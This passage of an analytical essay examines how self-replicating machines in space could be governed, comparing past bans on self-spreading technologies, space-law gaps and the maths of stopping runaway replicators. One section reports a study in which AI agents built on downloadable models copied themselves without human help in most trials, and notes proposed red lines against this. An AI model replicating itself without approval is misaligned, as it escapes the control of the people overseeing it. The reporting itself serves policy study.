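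JordanStone proposes that the pursuers invite early settlers to join, but admits that the idea has "bad vibes" and that settled systems may be able to defend themselves. Forethought thinks it imprudent to send probes first and nightwatchmen later, because a rogue system might outrun or overpower a late guard. It makes exceptions for very slow probes and those that can't replicate. The nightwatchman has to be ready before anyone launches the first probe that could win a race or cause a galactic disaster, and nobody yet knows how capable such a probe would have to be.

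Forethought would not trust any present government with this much power, because tools for finding terrorists can also be used to find dissidents. It expects engineers will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely limited tasks. If engineers can't give strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce the narrow code and nothing else, Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal. Since it also rejects letting colonists govern themselves entirely, expansion would then have to wait until somebody found another way to enforce the code.

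## Whether bans on self-spreading technologies have held

Every position discussed so far depends at some point on people following a rule. Even Forethought's nightwatchman works only if everybody waits until it is ready. Nobody can yet break such a rule in space, but people have tried to restrain several things on Earth that copy themselves or spread on their own. Those attempts are the nearest thing we have to evidence about whether societies would refuse dangerous replicators.

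### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one species into another. Bacteria that carried the new DNA would copy it whenever they divided, and some might escape. In 1974 leading researchers agreed to suspend the work until somebody had assessed the hazards. In February 1975, 155 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume it.

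*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, describes a meeting of 83 people from American institutions, 51 from other countries and 21 journalists, who voted on the proposals by show of hands. Almost all of them agreed that most experiments could go ahead if each had adequate containment. The laboratory itself would provide physical containment. For biological containment, some participants used their free time to design safer bacteria and carriers for the DNA.

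The conference did much less about breaches, adding only an outline of how somebody might monitor compliance. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, the guidelines later became the model for those of the US National Institutes of Health, which could enforce its rules by withholding research grants from laboratories that ignored them. The institutes relaxed the rules within a few years, as the experiments went on without causing an outbreak.

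The rule held, but it only restricted how biologists did the work. They gave up some time and convenience, and kept a technique that the organisers' *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* already described as likely to be very useful. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for safeguards like Ellery's generation counter, but a poor one for Sagan and Newman's refusal to build self-replicating machines at all.

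### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention is a real ban. The United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. (Some of these agents, such as smallpox, spread from person to person. Anthrax does not.)

Britain's original draft would also have banned research and provided for on-site inspection. The two superpowers removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to the historian Milton Leitenberg's testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of its own weapons programme.

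The West learned of the Soviet biological weapons programme very slowly. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed tainted meat. The first significant intelligence on the programme came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He was a senior scientist at Biopreparat, the organisation that ran the programme. The American and British governments protested the following May. A University of Maryland presentation (2019) recounts how Ken Alibek, another Biopreparat scientist, delivered the draft of the Soviet denial to a deputy foreign minister, who said he knew none of it was true. The full extent of the violation emerged only in the 1990s, according to the University of Kent's *Biopreparat*. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest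 and most sophisticated of its kind.

Pasechnik defected more than 14 years after the treaty took effect. A NASA-style seed factory that doubled every year would become 16,384 factories in 14 years.

CBW Events (2026), which reports on meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention, accepts that the treaty lacks formal verification but gives it much of the credit for the fact that biological weapons did not become as widespread as many people had feared. That seems fair for ordinary weapons. The treaty has nearly 190 member states, and if all but a few obey it, the world is much safer than it would be without it. But a single violator is enough to defeat a ban on unbounded replicators, and by that standard the treaty failed before it took effect.

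Member states are still discussing how to strengthen it. Their working group ended its August 2026 session with a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The next session opens on 7 December.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth almost always uses only one of them. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the other. Immune systems, and the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check, might fail to recognise it. Of the five cases, this comes closest to an unbounded replicator, because people fear it would multiply with nothing to stop it.

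In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in containment, unless compelling evidence shows that they would be safe. Some of them were giving up their own goal. Adamala and Glass write in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they had begun working towards a mirror cell around 2018. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to one such project in 2019, and that researchers have since scaled back or abandoned work of this kind. The 38 scientists don't believe that anybody is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

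The researchers who stopped working toward mirror life gave up something personally, but society seems to lose very little. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits from mirror life. The main one would be mass-producing mirror molecules, which are useful as long-lasting drugs. Chemists may be able to make enough of these without living cells.

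The formal rules are still patchy. A UNESCO committee has called for a global moratorium, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* proposes a global forum to define red lines. The firmest rule so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms on 20 July 2026. Applicants must state in writing whether their research falls under the ban, and an independent board may audit up to 25 percent of the "no" answers each year. A scientist who fails to recognise and report banned work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

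Even at the maximum audit rate of 25 percent, somebody who filed one false statement a year would have a 24 percent chance (0.75⁵) of avoiding an audit for five years. An audit of the paperwork might also miss what was happening in the laboratory. Institutions that take no federal money are only encouraged to follow similar procedures, and according to a footnote, stopping all dangerous research by American entities would need a new law. There is also no binding global ban, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

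Zhu (2025), whose group has been trying since 2016 to build a simplified mirror ribosome (the machine in a cell that makes proteins), thinks moratoria on basic research are premature. The group took nearly four years to synthesise a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a whole cell would need hundreds to thousands of different components. Zhu would instead wait until someone assembles the first ordinary (non-mirror) self-replicating cell from biological parts. A mirror version would be much harder to build, so governments would still have time to write rules.

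Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reject this sort of waiting in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, because there are few reliable warning signs and it may be too late for containment once the first experiment succeeds. Zhu's checkpoint may also be closer than it looked in 2025. The Straits Times reports that a Minnesota group has since built a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, that copied its genome, grew and divided for a few generations. It isn't alive in the usual sense, so it probably doesn't count as the checkpoint, but waiting for a warning works only if everyone agrees on what counts as one.

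The absence of mirror life in 2026 doesn't show whether the norm against creating it is strong or weak, because WHO puts the ability to create it at least a decade away. Mint's opinion piece *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* therefore overstates the evidence by describing the halt as a moratorium that has held. Better evidence of the norm's strength is that experts gave up a project they had worked on for years, before anyone had forced them to.

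### Gene drives and self-spreading vaccines

A gene normally passes to half of an animal's offspring. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to nearly all of them, so it can spread through a wild population even if it does nothing for the animals that carry it. Suppose that a drive always converts the ordinary copy of the gene, does the animals no harm, and starts as 1 percent of the copies in a population that mates at random. After n generations, the share of ordinary copies left is

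0.99^(2^n).

After nine generations, that is about 0.6 percent. A small release can therefore change a whole population, which makes the method attractive for controlling invasive species or mosquitoes that carry malaria.

A self-spreading vaccine is a live virus that passes protection from treated animals to untreated ones. Around 2000, Spanish researchers tested one on wild rabbits on a small island. They injected 76 rabbits, and around half of the rest developed antibodies too.

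The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, campaign groups and Indigenous peoples' organisations, rejected a proposed moratorium by one vote in October 2025, according to GMWatch's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025). IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025) would have told members not to consider releasing modified wild organisms that could replicate and spread in nature, including those with gene drives. The assembly instead adopted a policy on synthetic biology, with 88 percent in favour. Revive & Restore, which promotes genetic technology in conservation, welcomed the result because over a million species face extinction and it wants to keep every option open.

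The moratorium would not have bound governments even if it had passed, and its operative wording was about releases, so laboratory research could have continued. Anyone who catches and sequences wild mosquitoes could detect a breach by finding a gene drive, but the drive would already be spreading by then.

### AI systems that copy themselves

In March 2024 a group of AI scientists met in Beijing and proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. The rule appears in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* and also covers an AI system that builds new systems at least as capable as itself. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton were among those who called for red lines, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

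Nine months later, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They tested systems built on two publicly downloadable models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, which copied themselves without human help in 50 and 90 percent of trials respectively. The trials showed that the systems could copy themselves, not that they would disobey people to do so, but the Beijing wording prohibits the ability itself. The World Economic Forum (2025) sets a weaker red line, unauthorised self-replication, which would allow a system that could copy itself but never did so without permission.

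Governments and companies have mostly adopted tests and risk assessments instead of the ban. The Fudan researchers note that OpenAI and Google were already testing their leading models for self-replication and reporting the lowest level of risk. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set limits on severe risks, but each could choose its own. The preamble of the European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, mentions models that copy themselves as a risk to consider, but the Act's list of prohibited practices doesn't include them. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) still covers loss of control, so the debate over which risks are unacceptable continues.

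### Comparing the cases

The table compares these cases with replicators in space on four properties that could affect whether a ban holds. The entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Benefit forgone | Capable actors | Visibility of a breach | Harm to the violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Small, since work continued | Specialist laboratories, then many more | Low until publication | Laboratory staff at risk first |
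| Biological weapons | Small for most states, large in Soviet eyes | Few large programmes, more small ones | Very low without inspections | Possible through leaks |
| Mirror bacteria | Small | None yet | Low before release | Severe, along with everyone else |
| Gene drives and self-spreading vaccines | Large | Specialist laboratories | High after release | Shared with neighbours |
| AI systems that copy themselves | Large | Few at the frontier, many with downloadable models | Low from outside | Uncertain |
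| Replicators in space | Large | Few at first, many later | High at launch, low at a distant site | Small if the copies are far away |

The size of the benefit given up fits the outcomes best. Scientists accepted restraint over recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria, where they gave up little. Where the benefits were large, the proposed moratorium on gene drives narrowly failed and the AI red line has remained mostly a proposal. The weapons treaty fits the same pattern, since most members had little use for biological weapons, while Soviet leaders thought they had a great deal to gain and cheated. Five cases are too few to prove much, though, and the properties overlap. Mirror life, for example, has few possible makers as well as few benefits, so either could explain the restraint.

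How easily a breach can be detected doesn't distinguish the bans that held from those that failed, because someone could have broken almost any of them unnoticed. Detectability matters more for how long a breach lasts, as the Soviet case shows.

The record gives only limited support for the idea that people won't build what could hurt them. The leak at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens, but the programme continued. Danger to the violator also deters only people who believe in it. A mirror bacterium would presumably threaten its maker as much as anybody, yet Kalra and colleagues expect that some people might pursue one anyway, because they reject the warnings, trust their own containment or want a weapon they think they can control.

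### What is different about space

The obvious difference is that a mirror bacterium would produce little that chemists can't make in other ways, whereas a self-replicating lunar factory could be worth a great deal to its owner. Mint lists the conditions that made the mirror-life halt possible: the field agreed that the harm would be impossible to contain, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability, the community was small, no state had staked its position on developing it first, and the pioneers could be persuaded to stop. Only the small community clearly applies to replicators in space today. Ellery, one of that field's pioneers, thinks engineers can keep the machines under control and wants to build them.

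But how much benefit people would forgo depends on what is banned. Freitas and Gilbreath's growth plan stopped at 40 units, and a company that wanted a million tons of solar cells would have no use for factories that copied themselves without limit. A ban on only unbounded replicators would let it have nearly everything it wanted. Scientists are trying something similar with mirror life by banning the organisms but not mirror molecules, though they disagree about whether to draw the line before or after the mirror ribosome.

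A narrower ban is easier to accept but harder to check, because a lawful factory and an unlawful one look the same until the unlawful one passes its limit. If a licence allowed 1,000 factories, inspectors came every five years, and the factories could double in number each year, an owner who started cheating just after one inspection could have 32,000 by the next.

Self-replication could also increase the number of capable actors. Only a few governments and companies could land a 100-ton seed on the Moon, and they would need large rockets that everybody can see. The Outer Space Treaty already makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. Other technologies spread as well, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board expects cheaper methods to widen the range of people who could attempt mirror life. But a replicator manufactures the equipment a new actor needs. If each of the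 40 factories in Freitas and Gilbreath's plan went to a different owner, one capable actor would become 40 in three generations, and none of the new ones would need a rocket from Earth.

Mirror bacteria and self-replicating machines also differ in the danger they pose to their makers. An escaped mirror bacterium would be in the same biosphere as the people who made it, while a machine that ran out of control on an asteroid might not harm its maker for years, and one released around another star might never do so. Distance also has an advantage, because a first accident on the Moon could not spread to Earth, and people would have a chance to deal with it that they might not have with an escaped mirror bacterium.

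### How hopeful the record is

An optimist can point out that restraint has come early, and from the people best placed to break it. Adamala and her colleagues gave up mirror cells at least a decade before anyone could make one, on the basis of an argument and before anyone was harmed. Asilomar shows that competitive scientists will accept safety rules almost unanimously if the rules let them keep working. Even the weapons treaty, which has no inspectors, seems to have kept most countries from making the weapons it bans. If the first builders of seed factories are few and know one another, they could agree on limits that would barely hinder them, and inspection could start with the first landing. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends much the same order for mirror life, starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments to prepare for stronger government action.

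A pessimist would say that none of these rules has been tested under the conditions a ban on space replicators would face. Asilomar allowed the technology, and nobody can yet break the rule on mirror life. A powerful government had a strong reason to break only one binding ban, and it secretly violated that ban from the start. When a technology was valuable, as with gene drives and AI, most people preferred managing the risk to giving it up. A replicator in space would be valuable, profitable to copy and eventually within reach of many owners, and one successful violation could be enough for containment to fail.

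A total ban on replicators would probably fail, because it would require people to give up a large benefit forever, and none of the examples here shows people doing that. A limit on numbers is more likely to hold, at least while there are few builders and inspectors can reach every site. The Soviet programme suggests that inspection must be mandatory. The negotiators of 1971 removed on-site inspection from the British draft, and it has proved very hard to restore.

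## What space law can enforce today

Space law already contains the kind of inspection right that negotiators cut from the Biological Weapons Convention. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty, the 1967 agreement that underlies the rest of space law, lets any member state visit another member's stations and equipment on the Moon or an asteroid. Visitors must give reasonable notice and allow visits in return. Neither this treaty nor the four later ones collected with it (United Nations, 2002) mentions self-replicating machines.

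Suppose a company in Luxembourg buys a launch from Florida and lands a 100-ton seed factory on the Moon. Luxembourg licenses it to grow to 40 factories, the number in Freitas and Gilbreath's plan. The number of factories doubles every year and continues to grow past 40.

### What the company may do

Article I leaves every state free to explore and use the Moon, and Article II rules out any national claim to it. Some governments think this allows private mining. According to *Space governance*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the United States passed a law in 2015 that recognises private property rights in space, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have since passed their own.

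Self-replicating factories might not violate Article II of the Outer Space Treaty even if they covered the whole Moon. *Is space a Global Common?* (Martinez and Johnson, 2026) argues that the article doesn't prohibit any physical act and means only that no amount of use or occupation can turn lunar ground into national territory. If one factory took up a square kilometre and the number of factories doubled every year, they would cover the Moon's 38 million square kilometres in just over 25 years. On this reading, the country responsible for them would still have gained no territory. The factories would conflict with Article I long before then, because it guarantees free access to all areas, but the treaty sets no limit on how much ground one user can occupy.

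The 1979 Moon Agreement comes closer to setting a limit on growth. Its members may use only the area a station needs, and they must report every year whether the station's purpose has changed. But a factory that keeps copying itself always needs more room, and it could double between reports. The agreement also has few members. Martinez and Johnson count 17 remaining after Saudi Arabia's withdrawal, and neither Luxembourg nor any leading space power is among them.

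The main legal control is Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those activities. Luxembourg would have to license the factory and keep monitoring it. The US Federal Aviation Administration would also review the payload, and could block the launch if it would endanger public safety, national security or the country's treaty obligations. Both governments have the most power before the launch. Afterwards the American review is over, and Luxembourg may have to rely on whatever data the company sends back.

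### Whether a copy is a space object

Under Article VIII, a state keeps jurisdiction and control over any launched object on its register. Luxembourg and the United States would probably both count as launching states, and would have to agree which of them registers the seed. The copies, however, are never launched. *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before* (Perry, 2026) concludes that an object built from materials found in space has no state of registry, so no state has jurisdiction over it on that basis.

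Mineiro and Lal (2014), in *Legal Uncertainties Related to Additive Manufacturing in Space*, knew of no case of a state registering an object made in space. They do find a way to bring some copies under the registration rules. The United States has registered objects released from the International Space Station, which implies that a space station can serve as a launch facility. If a lunar factory can too, then building a probe there and sending it to an asteroid would count as a launch, and a state would have to register the probe. This reasoning doesn't cover a copy that stays on the ground next to the factory that built it. A copy that was still attached might count as a component of the registered factory, but a free-standing one probably wouldn't.

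Imported parts could matter legally as well as practically. Perry describes an older view, from the space lawyer Stephen Gorove, that a structure assembled in space from registered components stays under the jurisdiction of the state that registered them. On this view, a copy with computer chips from Earth would have some legal connection to Luxembourg, though a weak one, because cargo normally loses its link to the ship's registration once unloaded. A copy made entirely from lunar rock has no such connection, so the machines that Earth can't stop by withholding supplies are also the hardest to bring under the registration rules.

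The gap matters less while the company is in business, because Article VI applies to activities and not only to objects. Running the 41st factory is still a Luxembourg company's activity in space, so Luxembourg can order it to stop. If the company sells 20 factories abroad, the buyers' government presumably takes over supervision and may be less strict. It is unclear whose activity the copying is if the company goes bankrupt or the machines stop obeying it.

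### Who pays for the damage

Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a launching state must pay for damage on the Earth's surface even if it was not at fault, but it must pay for damage in space only if it, or somebody it is responsible for, was at fault. If a copy of a self-replicating machine dug up another country's rover, the rover's owners would have to show that the copy was a space object with a launching state, and then trace the fault through several generations of machines. Mineiro and Lal leave open whether a state that launches a manufacturing device is liable for what the device makes.

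If the claim succeeded, the victim could demand the whole sum from the United States, because the rocket left from Florida and states that launch something jointly are each liable for all of the damage. That gives the American reviewers a reason to ask what a payload will build. But the convention covers only death, injury and damage to property, so it would not cover using up an asteroid that nobody owned.

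The procedure is also slow compared with how fast the machines replicate. The victim has a year to file a claim, and diplomats have a year to settle it. Appointing a claims commission can take another six months, and the commission then has a year to decide. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the process takes three and a half years, and the number of factories grows elevenfold. The commission's decision is only a recommendation unless both sides have agreed to be bound by it. The commission rules on compensation, so it could not order anyone to switch the factories off.

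### Contamination and interference

Article IX requires states to show due regard for one another's interests and to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds. A government that has reason to think a project might interfere harmfully with other countries' activities must consult them first, and those countries can also request consultations. Luxembourg should therefore talk to other lunar operators before it approves the seed's launch, though none of them could veto it.

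The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, turns the contamination rule into technical standards through its planetary protection policy. The policy sorts missions into five categories by destination and planned activity. Its main purpose is to protect the search for life, so a Mars lander must meet strict limits on the microbes it carries, while missions to many asteroids face almost no requirements. A sterile replicator could easily meet these standards. The treaty doesn't define contamination, so one could argue that unwanted machines contaminate a world as much as unwanted microbes do, but COSPAR wrote its categories for biology. The policy is voluntary, although the major space agencies apply it to their own missions.

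### Who could stop the factories

For the lunar factories, the powers to order a shutdown and to carry one out look roughly like this:

| Body | Power to order a shutdown | Ability to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Yes | Yes, while the machines obey |
| Luxembourg | Yes, by ordering the company | Through the company, or with its own command link |
| The United States | Doubtful, unless it registered the seed | Only by sending a mission, if the company won't cooperate |
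| Other states | No, but they can visit and ask for consultations | Only by sending a mission |
| UN Security Council | Yes, if it finds a threat to peace and no permanent member vetoes the order | Only through member states |
| Claims commission, COSPAR | No | No |

Everything near the top of the table depends on a working command link. If the link fails, somebody has to go there to disable the machines. A country that disabled a registered factory without permission would be interfering with another state's jurisdiction. An unregistered copy may lack that protection, although it could still be the company's property. The lack of registration makes copies harder to supervise but might also make them legally easier to remove. The treaty forbids weapons tests and military manoeuvres on the Moon, which would limit rehearsals for a removal.

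Newer agreements add more coordination than enforcement. The United States and seven other countries launched the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for civil space exploration, in 2020. NASA (2026) welcomed Uzbekistan as the 77th signatory in October and has since announced Vietnam as the 78th. Russia and China were not among the signatories in May 2026, according to Tech Times' *Artemis Accords Update* (2026). Signatories promise to be transparent and to avoid interfering with one another, partly by announcing "safety zones" around their operations. A zone can change as the operation changes, so a growing factory could claim a growing zone. The accords aren't binding, as Perry points out, and China and Russia are planning a lunar programme with its own rules.

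The UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space has a working group on the law of space resources, whose job is to recommend principles. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) lists the group's meeting of 24 September 2026 as the first of six planned between the regular sessions. The committee adopts documents by consensus, so one member with a lunar mining industry could block a limit on growth. Even if the principles included a limit, governments would still have to write it into their own licences.

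### How the anti-satellite norm spread

A norm can still spread without anyone to enforce it. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile and scattered debris through low orbit. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of this kind, and that December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for a resolution calling on other countries to do the same. The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space* reports that 38 states have made this commitment, including all 27 members of the European Union.

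Most of the countries that have pledged not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests give up little, because they have no such missile to test. Of the four countries that have destroyed a satellite in orbit with a missile (the United States, Russia, China and India), only the United States has made the pledge. The pledge also covers only tests, so a country can keep the weapon. The norm probably still has some effect. A destructive test leaves debris that other countries can track, so everybody would know who had broken the norm.

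A pledge to cap self-replicating factories could start as the anti-satellite pledge did, with one government and no treaty. It would be most useful if the countries able to land a seed factory joined early, but the anti-satellite pledge has done worst at recruiting the countries able to run the tests it bans. If capable countries stayed out, it would matter more than it does for missile tests, because one uncapped factory could be enough to defeat the pledge.

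Binding rules have been harder to agree on. China and Russia have proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space, but the United States and several allies oppose it, partly because it lacks effective verification, according to News India Times' *At UNGA, India reaffirms support for a legally binding treaty* (2026). India sees the draft as a constructive basis for talks and also wants a treaty that inspectors could verify. It told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October that voluntary measures could complement a binding treaty but not replace it.

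### Rules for factories that copy themselves

Perry's proposals are about liability in general, but they would close much of the gap in the lunar case. States would require operators to register objects built in space, and the state of registry would take on the liability that a launching state has now. Alternatively, the registered operator of each object would be liable for any harm it caused, with compulsory insurance if necessary. An insurer would then have a financial reason to ask how a factory stops copying itself.

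Perry's more ambitious version lets operators register in one country of their choice, as shipowners do. This would avoid slow negotiations between governments, but an owner who wanted no limit on copies could pick the country with the loosest rules. States would therefore have to agree on a minimum standard first. Perry also expects distant settlements to develop their own courts and laws eventually, so more governments would have to keep to the standard.

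Registering every copy would soon become unmanageable. In its twentieth year of doubling, the company would have to register more than half a million new factories, or about 10,000 a week. The 1975 Registration Convention also asks for a launch date and orbital details, and a copy on the ground has neither. It would be simpler to register each site with a maximum number of machines. COSPAR could be a model for the technical rules, with a replicator category that sets conditions based on how much of itself a machine can make and how fast.

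80,000 Hours treats self-replicating probes as a current governance question and asks what rules people want for sending instructions to automated spacecraft after they leave Earth. It also suggests that arms control may be easier before anyone has built or tested the weapon. A cap on factories could likewise be easier now, since no company yet has a lunar factory to defend.

Enforcing a cap would require someone other than the owner to count the machines. Orbiting cameras could do much of this on the Moon, and visits under Article XII could check what the cameras missed, such as underground machinery. Inspectors would also want to compare the count with the owner's imports of chips and bearings, and to test regularly that the stop command works. They would have to check at least once every doubling time, which is one year for this factory.

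Governments are working on a small part of this for satellites. A UN expert group is drafting recommendations on round-the-clock contact points for operators and on sharing orbital data, according to WAM's *UAE reaffirms commitment to international cooperation, space sustainability at UN* (2026). These measures are meant to prevent collisions, so a lunar version would have to add production counts. It would also need a wider right of inspection, because Article XII covers only equipment on the Moon and other celestial bodies. That leaves out a factory floating in free space, including one that has used up its asteroid.

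## Whether a runaway system could be stopped inside one solar system

If the law fails and the machines don't respond to the command to stop, somebody has to physically disable them. Success depends mostly on how early people notice a runaway system and how quickly it doubles.

### Detection and doubling

Suppose a 100-ton seed, the size of NASA's lunar factory, lands in the asteroid belt and doubles its mass every year. The belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms, so converting all of it takes

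log₂(2.4 × 10^21 / 10^5) ≈ 54 doublings.

If astronomers notice the machines at 10^12 kilograms, about the mass of an asteroid one kilometre across, the machines have doubled 23 times and have 31 doublings left before they consume the whole belt. They have used less than a billionth of it, and people have 31 years to save the rest. If nobody notices until 1 percent of the belt is gone, people have less than seven years.

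Now give the defenders a thousand times as much industry, or 10^15 kilograms. (That is roughly the mass of everything people have built on Earth, though most of that is concrete and gravel.) If both sides double every year, the defenders stay a thousand times larger. If the rogue system doubles in 0.9 years, it gains a ninth of a doubling each year, and the lead disappears after

log₂(1000) / (1/0.9 − 1) ≈ 90 years.

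Both results are less reassuring than they look, because the asteroid belt would run out first. Defenders who start with 10^15 kilograms and double every year would use up the whole belt in 21 years. To keep their lead, they would have to consume the asteroids, which is what they were trying to prevent. If they stop growing, a rogue system that doubles every year catches up in ten years, so a large lead is useful mainly if they act on it early.

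Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, gives a formula for how much force they need. Let t be the time a defensive machine takes to find and disable a rogue machine of its own mass, and T the time the rogue machine takes to copy itself. Defenders can keep the rogue population from growing if

defensive mass ≥ (t/T) × rogue mass.

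Freitas developed the formula for microscopic robots, but it also applies to factories. If t is one month and T is one year, containing 10^12 kilograms of rogue machines requires about 83 million tons of interceptors. A fleet of 100 million tons would be large enough on the day of detection, but the machines would outgrow it in about three months. Flights between asteroids can take months or years, so a one-month average is possible only if many of the interceptors are already nearby.

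To end the outbreak, defenders have to find every machine that can still copy itself. Destroying 99.9999 percent of ten million factories would leave ten, which could replace all the losses in 20 years.

The geometry of replication may help defenders. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that square factories built side by side can double only four times before the ones in the middle run out of free sides. After that, growth happens only at the edge, and in one layout the number of factories after n generations is 2n² − 6n + 8. After 54 generations there would be 5,516 factories, compared with 1.8 × 10^16 from unrestricted doubling. Machines that tunnel could do better, but they would still fall far short of doubling. A runaway system can therefore keep doubling only if it sends copies to new sites, which in the asteroid belt soon means other asteroids. Defenders who could stop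 those launches would slow the growth enormously without having to destroy any factories.

### What the heat would reveal

Freitas's study is about ecophagy, the consumption of the biosphere by microscopic replicators. The smallest plausible replicator could copy itself in about 100 seconds, so in theory a population could consume the biosphere in around three hours. In practice the machines would probably get too hot. Freitas assumes, following Drexler, that making each kilogram of them releases about 100 megajoules of heat. At full speed they would burn the biomass before they could use it. Consuming the biosphere slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, which Freitas treats as roughly the threshold for immediate detection, would take some 20 months. Faster replicators would run hotter, and satellites would detect them sooner.

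The "gray dust" scenario leaves much less time. Solar-powered replicators float in the air and build copies of themselves from carbon dioxide. Instruments could detect the replicators when they blocked 1 percent of sunlight, but 3.5 hours later they would block all of it. After that the machines would shade one another and stop multiplying exponentially, and they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the atmosphere. Freitas proposes sweeping the atmosphere with a fleet of robots that can't replicate, launched from a million sites and carrying a very fine net. One sweep would take about 24 hours.

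Freitas concludes that vigilant monitoring could detect all of these scenarios early. Early detection helps against gray dust only if the nets are ready beforehand. He therefore recommends continuous infrared surveillance from satellites and a long research programme on countermeasures, including ways to tell friendly machines from hostile ones. He also calls for an immediate international moratorium on building replicators that forage for themselves, though not on simulating them.

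Heat would be less of an obstacle to replicators in space. Rock doesn't burn, and a factory on an asteroid can radiate its heat away, but that heat would make the machines visible. If building each kilogram takes 100 megajoules, a 10^12-kilogram system that doubles in a year gives off about 3 × 10^12 watts. An asteroid in the middle of the belt would have to be about 150 kilometres across to absorb and re-radiate that much sunlight. In the infrared, a system with the mass of a one-kilometre asteroid would therefore shine like an asteroid 150 times as wide. The 100-megajoule figure is rough, since steel takes less energy to make and computer chips take far more, but even a tenth of the heat would be conspicuous.

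The early stages are much harder to see. The seed gives off about 300 kilowatts of heat, as much as a rock 50 metres across. After ten doublings, the factories together radiate as much as an asteroid 1.5 kilometres across, and the belt has around a million asteroids of roughly that size. If ten million factories were spread out on separate rocks, they would give off the same total heat as a cluster, but each would look like a 50-metre boulder. Detection at 10^12 kilograms therefore assumes that the factories are clustered, or that somebody notices the traffic between them.

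A builder who wanted to hide the system could also slow its growth. Doubling every two years instead of every year halves the heat it gives off at any given size, but it also gives defenders twice as long to find the system.

### How fast industry could double

The NASA study's one-year doubling time was only a trial value, but recent estimates for automated industry are close to it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. It estimates that if AI systems and robots did all the work and nobody invented anything new, physical output could double about once a year. With the time needed to build factories included, doubling would still take well under two years, or closer to two without fossil fuels. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from Binder's longer series, adds changes such as cheaper,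 shorter-lived equipment and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

Factories run by people grow more slowly. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that production of robotic arms doubles every eight years and production of four-legged robots every ten months, though from a much smaller base. In the most comparable historical cases, wars sped up production growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

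The doubling time changes the defenders' timetable a great deal:

| Doubling time | Basis | Years from seed to 10^12 kg | Further years to the whole belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Fast end of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* | 8 | 10 |
| 1 year | Binder's main estimate | 23 | 31 |
| 2 years | Binder, without fossil fuels | 47 | 62 |
| 8 years | Robotic arms today, from Denain and Rivière | 190 | 250 |

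Binder's figures describe industry on Earth, where ore, water and air are easy to get, so Marinko's doubts about asteroid metallurgy apply to all of them. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. That bottleneck may be no tighter in the asteroid belt. Sunlight there is about a seventh as strong as near Earth, but a panel in open space loses none of it to clouds or night, so it would collect about as much energy as a panel at an average spot on the ground.

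The defenders' economy will probably grow more slowly than the runaway system, because it has people to support. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months. If the runaway system reinvested everything and doubled every year, it would erase a thousandfold lead by the defenders in 25 years, which is less than the 31 years the belt has left.

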